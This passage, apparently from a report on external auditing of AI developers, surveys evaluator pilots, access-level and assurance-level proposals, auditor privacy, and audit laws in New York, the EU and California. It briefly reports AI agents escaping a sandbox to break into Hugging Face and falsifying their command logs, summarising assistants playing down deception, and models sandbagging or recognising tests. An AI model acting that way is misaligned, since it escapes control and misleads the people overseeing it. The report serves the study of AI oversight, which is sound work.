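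OpenAI announced its own pilot in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. METR would look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire would study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The other two were Apollo Research, which described its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, which described its part in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

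| Evaluator and company | Subject | Scale | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The Hugging Face incident | Three people, six days | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six people | METR publishes the results; Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
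| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Findings for the company and the public |

The OpenAI evaluators can receive source code, training data, monitoring records and versions of a model saved during training, but only as needed for each assessment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described this as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge and thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

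An employee may come across a problem in a meeting or a colleague's message, while an evaluator with access to one training run can find only problems that appear in that run. METR can at least set its own priorities within the run it is examining. The agreement on the Hugging Face incident also limited the investigators by putting training out of scope. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might have explained a good deal, but the investigators could not pursue it.

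### Who decides what they publish

Evaluators with deeper access have more to report, so publication carries more risk for the company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication.

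The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an employee may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and comparisons across developers, like the one in the Frontier Risk Report, are harder if evaluators cannot move between them. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect is sometimes what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the details of how OpenAI trained its research model might help a competitor, but they might also explain the attack.

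*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarised the companies' replies. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. Both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the sources, but by 8 October Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

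A company's right to approve a report is more dangerous than a right to redact it, because the company can block the report by withholding approval, and the public may never learn that it existed. Redaction removes only part of a report, and it does less harm if the evaluator can describe its effect.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, partly achieve this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. Readers may still see a conclusion without its evidence, and will then have to decide how far to trust Apollo.

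Conversations with employees fall under a stricter rule. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding. It would have worked at Equity Funding, where the new auditors could check what former employees told them by writing to the supposed policyholders. But at an AI company, the only other evidence may be in records that the company controls.

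## Proposals for how much access auditors should have

In 2026, METR, Apollo and the other outside evaluators negotiated their access with one company at a time. By then, researchers had been arguing for more than two years about what access an auditor should be able to insist on. Some wanted auditors to have the weights and the training records, while others thought queries and past results were enough for most purposes. In January 2026, two groups published graded scales of access.

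### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, the outside audits of leading models they knew of had relied almost entirely on queries. Google had lobbied the European Union to keep audits limited in this way. In 2021 it said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Touche Ross had held a similar view of program listings, but its auditors also had access to the client's documents and staff.

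Casper and colleagues listed five limitations of black-box audits:

- A system has far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Backdoors and unusual prompts that defeat the safeguards are easy to miss.
- The auditor cannot test a component, such as a filter on the answers, separately from the rest of the system.
- The results can mislead because they depend on the auditor's choice of inputs. A system may pass a simple discrimination test and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can correct those answers without correcting the flaw.
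- Explanations inferred from outputs often get cause and effect wrong. A language model's own account of a decision may not match how it reached the decision.
- The findings give developers little help with repairs. Training the model on the inputs that failed may leave the underlying cause in place.

They argued that white-box access gives auditors stronger attacks and a way to find evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to suit the user's politics. Querying the chatbot can turn up examples of this but cannot show that it never happens. If a classifier trained on the model's activations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor would have better grounds for ruling the behaviour out.

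This example is less convincing than it looks. A capable language model given the text "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly encode that fact, so the classifier will usually succeed. Its success does not show that the model panders. If the classifier fails, a better one might still have worked.

The argument for outside-the-box access is more practical. Fine-tuning a model properly can require settings that the developer took weeks or months to find, and an auditor who gets those settings can start at once. If auditors learn that an unrepresentative group rated the model's answers, they know which biases to look for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

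Later experiments support some of these claims better than others. Fine-tuning has the best record so far, and training data probably helped in the hidden-objective game, while tools for reading activations have done less well. Casper and colleagues also feared that black-box audits would become the norm and remain so. Within three years, Anthropic and OpenAI had both voluntarily given evaluators much deeper access.

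### An auditor's reply

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, answered each of the five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She does not guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how a system treated actual people. She agreed that a black-box auditor cannot study components separately, but did not consider this a flaw, because an auditor has to decide whether something is going wrong, and whoever repairs the system has to find out where.

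On misleading results, O'Neil replied that a system's reasoning does not matter as long as the system consistently passes well-designed discrimination tests. She thought explanations of algorithms were almost always nonsense, so she saw no loss in doing without them. As for repairs, an auditor paid to make them would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. EDP Analyzer had given a similar reason for objecting to auditors designing controls.

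O'Neil examines records of past decisions, which she gets from the company, sometimes because a regulator insists. She need not send the system any queries, so her method is not black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. It is close to auditing around the computer and has much the same strengths and weaknesses. She can examine the results that matter to people, but she can't audit a system that nobody has used yet, because it has no records.

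The two sides mostly have different audits in mind. O'Neil wants to know whether a system treats a known group of people badly, which is a question about rates. A lender that refuses too many applicants from one group will have thousands of records showing it. Casper and colleagues also want to know the worst thing a system could do, including things nobody has yet seen it do. For example, there may be no evidence that a model can help somebody attack a power grid until somebody uses it that way.

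The experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho fit this division, since activations helped much more in detecting lies than in detecting fairness gaps. O'Neil's reply is therefore persuasive for hiring or lending software, provided the records have not been falsified, but much less so for a general-purpose model before its release. She is right in both cases that auditors should leave repairs to others, but that does not remove the need for access to a model's internals, because auditors may have to fine-tune a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

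### Black-box access as the minimum

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur took a middle position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They compared access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. Two developers can use the same data or the same procedure and produce models that behave quite differently. Cen and Alur therefore argued that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model, because only it provides conclusive evidence about the system people will use.

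The other kinds of access can still reveal bad decisions. Around 2017, Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts, which promoted emotional and often misleading content. The company did not detect the effect until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the choice. They also accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which often matter in law.

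Cen and Alur give several practical reasons for starting with queries. Queries expose few secrets, work before release, and do not depend on how the developer built the system, so auditors can reuse a test on many products. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* adds that companies are becoming more secretive, which makes such methods more attractive. But Cen and Alur go too far when they say that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A model may recognise the test and behave differently, and the company may give the auditor a different model from the one it gives users.

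To decide how much more access an auditor needs, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test. They write the rule as a function g, and a system f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. Suppose an employer's software may select women at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below men's. Then

g(f) = (men's selection rate − women's selection rate) − 0.05.

The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the employer supplies records of 100 men and 100 women, and the software selected 50 of the men and 48 of the women. The observed gap is 2 points, but its standard error is about 7, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as 14. These records are too weak to overturn either presumption, so the employer passes if the auditor presumes that the software complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it does not.

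The presumption also affects what the company wants to disclose. An employer that passes by default has a reason to hand over as few records as possible, while one that fails by default would want to supply about 1,500 records for each group, enough to show that if the observed gap is 2 points, the true gap is very unlikely to exceed 5. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's rules on hiring software require "statistically significant" audits without saying which presumption applies. Similarly, a developer that had to prove a model safe before releasing it would have a reason to offer auditors deeper access, including the model's weights.

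*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* says that more data or computing power may make an audit possible when a company refuses deeper access, mainly when the system's outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

### Access levels for dangerous abilities

Charnock and colleagues designed their scale for outside tests of dangerous abilities. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, because a company can provide plenty of one but little of another. Anthropic, for instance, gave Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time usually have to rely on existing tests and cannot repeat the ones that fail.

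Each level in the table includes everything in the levels before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions saved during training, a version without refusal training, written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, control over sampling, filter responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, full access to filters |
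| Information | Hidden instructions, available tools, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

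In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered Level 2 achievable. They knew of no developer that had tried giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model.

The three dimensions affect each other. An evaluator with one week cannot read a thousand pages of internal reports, so extra information is of little use without extra time. Access to output probabilities can make up for some lost time by reducing the number of samples needed. But documents cannot replace access to the model, and an evaluator who has the full dataset but can only send queries may still miss a backdoor.

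The scale is less consistent in its details. Charnock and colleagues say Level 1 gives evaluators too little time to design their own tests, yet Levels 1 and 2 have the same minimum of 20 working days. They also include the design and measured performance of safety filters in the "minimal" information at Level 1, but elsewhere class this information as substantial. A company and an evaluator would do better to agree on the individual items than on a level number.

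### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues start from the conclusion an audit is meant to support. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how confident an auditor can be in that conclusion, much as financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Their proposed audit covers the whole company, including its computing hardware, security and decision-making, rather than just one model.

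These proposals widen the audit because a correct finding about one part of a company can give a false impression of the whole. An auditor may examine the company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier research model that only staff use. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may carry them out in pieces when it works as an agent. A company may also protect its public service well but its weights badly, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

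| Level | Length of audit | Main access | What the auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, output scores, some documents, written statements from the company | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's statements may be false, or better prompting might have worked | $300,000–600,000 |
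| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, or undisclosed models | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company may have tampered with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
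| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several audit teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call AAL-1 an audit. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and funders invested soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust a company's own claims.

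At AAL-3 and above, a certificate would automatically become invalid when the company made an important change. Continuous monitoring would reveal such changes, but the auditor would depend on the company's systems to do the monitoring, as with an embedded audit module.

Real arrangements do not always fit a single level. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had more access to internal records than AAL-1 provides but less access to the model.

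### A biological-weapons claim, level by level

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* describes an audit as judging a stated claim against evidence, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. If a developer claims that its model cannot give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, the auditor has to settle what counts as serious help, for whom, and which versions of the model the claim covers. Because the claim is that the model "cannot" help, rather than that it "will not", a model that could give such help but refuses to does not satisfy it.

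At AAL-1, the auditor uses a version of the model without refusal training and switches off the filters, so that refusals do not hide knowledge. Biologists write a private set of multiple-choice questions about the hardest steps. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The model scores 26 per cent. The auditor can report that several weeks of testing found no sign of the ability. The auditor would have learned more from a high score, because one convincing demonstration of serious help is enough to refute the claim that the model cannot provide it. Deeper access matters mainly when the auditor finds nothing and needs to know why.

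At AAL-2, the auditor has months and can investigate whether the model is scoring below its ability. If the company also allows fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues place at their Level 2, the auditor can train the model on a few correct answers and repeat the test. If the score jumps to 70 per cent on questions the training did not cover, the model probably already had the knowledge. The auditor can also search samples of the training data for papers on dangerous pathogens, rerun some of the developer's own biology tests, and check statistically that the model under audit is the one customers get.

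After a score of 70 per cent, the developer would have to withdraw its claim or argue instead that its safeguards prevent people from getting the help. To test the new claim, the auditor would switch the filters back on, have skilled attackers try to get past them, and measure how often the filters miss dangerous requests. Good results would provide little evidence about what happens if somebody steals the weights, so the audit would also have to cover the company's security.

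At AAL-3, the auditor can look for other models that the claim should cover, such as a research version trained further on biology for a pharmaceutical customer. The auditor can use computing records to find an undisclosed training run, which should show up as computing the company used but can't account for. If the company later gives the model a tool for searching scientific papers, the earlier conclusion no longer holds, and the auditor has to test the model with the tool. At AAL-4, the auditor would also assume that the company might falsify its computing records, and would check the hardware that produced them.

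Even with white-box access, the test questions are only a proxy for the real task, since no responsible auditor will have volunteers make a weapon. If the biologists who wrote the questions left out the step where a model would be most useful, white-box access will not reveal the omission.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

The most serious objection to deep access is that somebody could steal the weights. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor works through a supervised interface and the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on mock models and data, then submits the code for the developer to run on the real ones. For work that an interface cannot support, the auditor can use a secure room at the company.

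Even if the weights stay on the company's servers, an auditor may be able to reconstruct parts of the model from some outputs, including certain combinations of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer should be able to object to a particular request and have a third party settle the dispute. Charnock and colleagues would add accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each evaluator did, and limits on each person's access to what their task requires. Access can also be staged, so that an evaluator gets more sensitive items only when earlier tests call for them.

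Trade secrets are harder to contain because auditors can remember what they saw. Confidentiality agreements help, as do the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other. That comparison is fair for any one auditor, but an evaluator who works for four rival companies could unintentionally spread know-how among them.

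Other industries have managed comparable risks. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. But those inspectors work under treaties, and Casper and colleagues doubt whether AI companies without some legal backing could enforce protective measures as effectively on visiting auditors as on their own staff.

User privacy is a different problem because the users whose information is at stake are not party to the agreement. Training data may include posts from a company's other services, and logs contain private conversations. A system that lets auditors query a dataset without reading it can confirm whether a particular item is there, but it is little help in finding harmful material that nobody has described. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI model summarise records that are too sensitive to share.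 The assistants used in the OpenAI investigation left out data and played down deception, so an auditor would need some way to check such summaries against the originals.

### Protecting the auditor's secrets

Most of these safeguards let the developer watch the auditor. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that this can ruin the audit. An auditor also has secrets, above all the test questions and scoring method, and a developer who sees them can prepare the model for the test.

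They define the conflict with sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it needs to learn from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists when

P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅.

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. In the biological-weapons audit, the evaluator needs the weights, or at least the activations, which the developer guards. The developer wants to be sure that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The obvious way to check is to read the evaluator's queries, but they contain the biologists' questions, which could themselves be dangerous.

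With an ordinary API, the evaluator's only protection is the developer's promise not to keep the queries. The organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems, and held back their fully private set for this reason. The mock-model scheme has the same weakness, because the developer reads and approves the auditor's code. ZKAudit hides the developer's data and weights, but the developer still sees the auditor's questions.

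Bucknall and colleagues discuss three possible ways to protect the secrets of developers and auditors. If both sides could agree on a neutral intermediary, it could see their secrets and pass on only the results. Cryptography might one day prove that a developer is not recording an auditor's queries, but they knew of no work on this. The most developed option is to use secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, though only on small models outside production.

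Keeping tests secret from the developer can also make an audit less effective. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can share what it knows about the model without seeing the tests. The evaluators may waste some time rediscovering known faults, but this seems acceptable if it prevents the developer from preparing for the tests.

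### Cost, expertise and capture

Deep audits take money and staff from both the auditor and the developer. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the estimates may be low, given that Anthropic and Accenture planned to invest much more. Even several million dollars a year would be less than the average S&P 500 company pays for its financial audit. The developer's engineers also lose time helping auditors. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single liaison officer and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything each time.

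Experienced auditors cannot be trained quickly, even with more money. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists finding enough of them among the challenges for the assurance levels. An audit of the biological-weapons claim needs biologists, security specialists and people who can fine-tune a large model, and few organisations employ all three. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire subcontractors for the missing skills, and that an accreditation scheme certify who is competent in what.

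An auditor can also become too close to the company that pays it. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. They also want a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Deep access makes these rules more important, because an auditor who depends on a company's goodwill for access could lose that access as well as the fee.

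The people proposing these rules have interests of their own. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, organizations that later became embedded evaluators. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI to promote such audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute planned pilot audits but did not aim to become an auditor itself, which reduces the conflict of interest.

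### Stating the access behind a finding

Casper and colleagues wanted every audit to disclose what access the auditor had, because a clean result means little to readers who don't know this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a checklist. An audit card states who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also states the assumptions, the limitations and the reasons for the main choices.

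Researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. Only seven reports gave any details of the evaluators' access and resources, and none of the seven earned full marks for it. Only three disclosed anything about how the company had selected or paid the people involved. No report stated what would make its findings out of date. The researchers also reviewed 21 laws, standards and company policies, two of which called for reports to include the auditor's access and resources.

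For the biological-weapons audit, part of a card might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot give serious help to a person without specialist training |
| Versions examined | The release candidate, with and without refusal training |
| Model access | Output probabilities and fine-tuning through an interface; no activations |
| Information | Summary of the training data; two internal test reports, one with redactions |
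| Time and staff | 30 working days, five people |
| Payment | The developer paid a fixed fee |
| Findings lapse if | The developer trains the model further, or gives it new tools |

This card, unlike the label "grey-box audit", shows that the auditors could have caught a model that was holding back but could not have known about other models at the company.

Staufer and colleagues admit that a card can contain false statements and that filling one in takes time that small audit teams may not have. The auditor can vouch for the queries, the days spent and the fee. But if the developer supplied the wrong version of the model, the auditor may record the version incorrectly without knowing.

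## What laws and agreements let auditors see

An auditor who fills in an audit card can record that the developer withheld its training data, but can rarely force the developer to hand it over. Financial auditors have more power to obtain information, and recent AI laws and bills copy some of those powers.

### The power to withhold an opinion

Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, an auditor has the right to see a company's books, accounts and vouchers at any time. The auditor can also demand explanations from directors and employees, who commit an offence if they knowingly mislead the auditor or delay answering without good reason. American auditors rely more on their contract with the client, in which management agrees to make records and staff available. Federal law also forbids the officers of a public company to mislead or coerce its auditor.

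Auditors call it a scope limitation when a client still withholds something important. Suppose an insurer opens its files but forbids the auditor to write to policyholders, and the auditor has no other way to confirm that the policies exist. If the policies are a small part of the business, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for possible errors in that part. If they are most of the business, the auditor disclaims an opinion or resigns.

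This threat works because the company needs the opinion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a public company's annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it because of a scope limitation. Lenders often require audited accounts too. An AI evaluator can also refuse to give a conclusion, but in most places the developer can still release the model.

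### What the 1974 standard required

A right to see records is of limited use to an auditor who does not know which ones to ask for. In December 1974 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 3 (SAS No. 3), which covered how electronic data processing (EDP) affects an auditor's study of a client's controls. If a client used a computer for significant accounting work, the auditor had to understand the whole system, however simple or complex, well enough to identify its essential controls.

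The auditor began with a preliminary review of how transactions moved through the manual and computerised parts of the system. SAS No. 3 divided the computer controls into general controls and application controls. General controls covered the whole installation and included separating programmers from operators, approving program changes and limiting who could use the files. Application controls, such as the 80-hour limit in the payroll program, each applied to a single task.

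After the review, an auditor who wanted to rely on the controls had to test them. An auditor who found the controls too weak, or thought that testing them would cost more than it saved, could check the accounts in other ways. SAS No. 3 did not require any particular technique. It allowed auditing around the computer, but the auditor first had to learn enough about the computer to justify that choice.

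AI auditors have no comparable standard. A new Illinois law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet settled what those are for AI safety. The auditor and the developer therefore have to negotiate what counts as necessary access.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

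impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The auditor normally works from historical data on how the tool treated real applicants. Under the city's rules, an employer that has already used the tool can rely on other employers' data only if it has given the auditor its own. If there is too little historical data, the auditor can use test data, but the published summary must include the reason for doing so and the source of the test data.

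*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law does not specify what access the auditor should have to the tool. The auditor can do the required calculation on a spreadsheet without running the software. An auditor who had only the employer's file could not tell if the employer had left rejected applicants out of it. In the example above, leaving out 20 rejected women would raise the women's selection rate to 40 out of 80 and the ratio from 0.8 to 1.

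Some auditors ask for more than the law does, though an employer can hire a less demanding auditor instead. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who audit under Local Law 144, treats checks on a company's governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous calculation. These checks resemble the preliminary review in SAS No. 3.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective system of audits. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled these questions themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting data.

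Employers published few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and counts 19 audits published in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law or did not use a tool it covered. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

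New York City enforced its AI hiring law mostly by waiting for complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the State Comptroller, who called the enforcement system "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the responsible department. The staff also re-examined 32 companies that the department had checked, and found at least 17 possible violations where the department had found one.

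### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives private auditors much clearer rights. It applies to online services such as social networks, and its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these companies must pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

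The company must give the auditor "access to all relevant data and premises" and answer oral or written questions. It must not hamper the audit or unduly influence it. More detailed rules from 2023 extend this access to staff, computer systems and the algorithms that the auditor needs to test. An auditor who cannot examine something or reach a conclusion about it must explain why in the report. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

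The company still chooses its auditor, within limits. The auditor must not sell it other services connected with the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit. The same firm cannot audit a company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

The company must also publish the report, though it can remove confidential information. Not every audit law requires publication, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) argues that unpublished reports limit public knowledge of how to audit algorithms.

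Among AI-related rules in force, Article 37 is the closest to a financial auditor's right of access. However, it covers what a platform does with its algorithms, such as recommending videos. It applies to AI developers only if they run a large platform or search engine, which most do not.

### Source code as a last resort

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives its strongest access rights to public authorities. For high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, Article 74 gives national authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the data the developer used for training and testing, remotely if necessary.

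An authority must make a reasoned request to see the source code, and two conditions must be met. The code must be necessary for judging whether the system complies, and tests based on the data and documents must have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". Touche Ross's auditors also turned to the program listing last.

The comparison fails because a payroll program's listing contained all its rules, whereas a neural network's source code may describe only the architecture and the training procedure. Most of what determines the network's behaviour is in its weights. Because Article 74 does not mention weights, an authority could complete all these steps and receive only the source code, which is less useful.

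Another part of the Act lets some outside assessors ask for the model itself. Some high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, may need approval from a notified body before they go on sale. Notified bodies are often private companies authorised by a government, and the developer chooses and pays the one that assesses its product. A notified body can ask for the trained model, including its parameters, once it has exhausted all other reasonable means. If the developer refuses, the notified body can withhold the certificate that the developer needs to sell the product legally. This power is closer to a financial auditor's than anything else in the Act, but most high-risk systems do not need outside approval.

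The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

Article 92 covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026, and a developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

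The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts would have a public authority's power behind them, and the developer would neither choose nor pay them.

### The code of practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

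Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators, as well as their own staff, test such models. A developer can go without outside evaluators only if its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests. Charnock and colleagues later suggested the same period as a minimum.

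After release, signatories should also give some outside researchers free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards. Signatories should not train on the researchers' test questions without permission. This partly addresses Bucknall and colleagues' concern about auditors' secrets.

How much access these commitments require depends largely on how "adequate" is interpreted. An evaluator who thinks API access is inadequate has no right under the code to demand the activations. The evaluator can complain, and the AI Office can then decide whether to use its own powers.

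### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It doesn't require audits. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

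SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

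A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that changes to the bill had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually caused harm. Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the first and third categories did not apply. The damage was far too small for the second.

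The fourth category is less clear-cut. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and ExploitGym measured hacking. Some agents had falsified the record of their commands, so the state could perhaps have argued that this category applied, but it would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a state official said at a hearing in August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

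OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under a wider reporting duty, the state would learn of more incidents, but outside auditors might not, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

### Illinois and the right to "materials"

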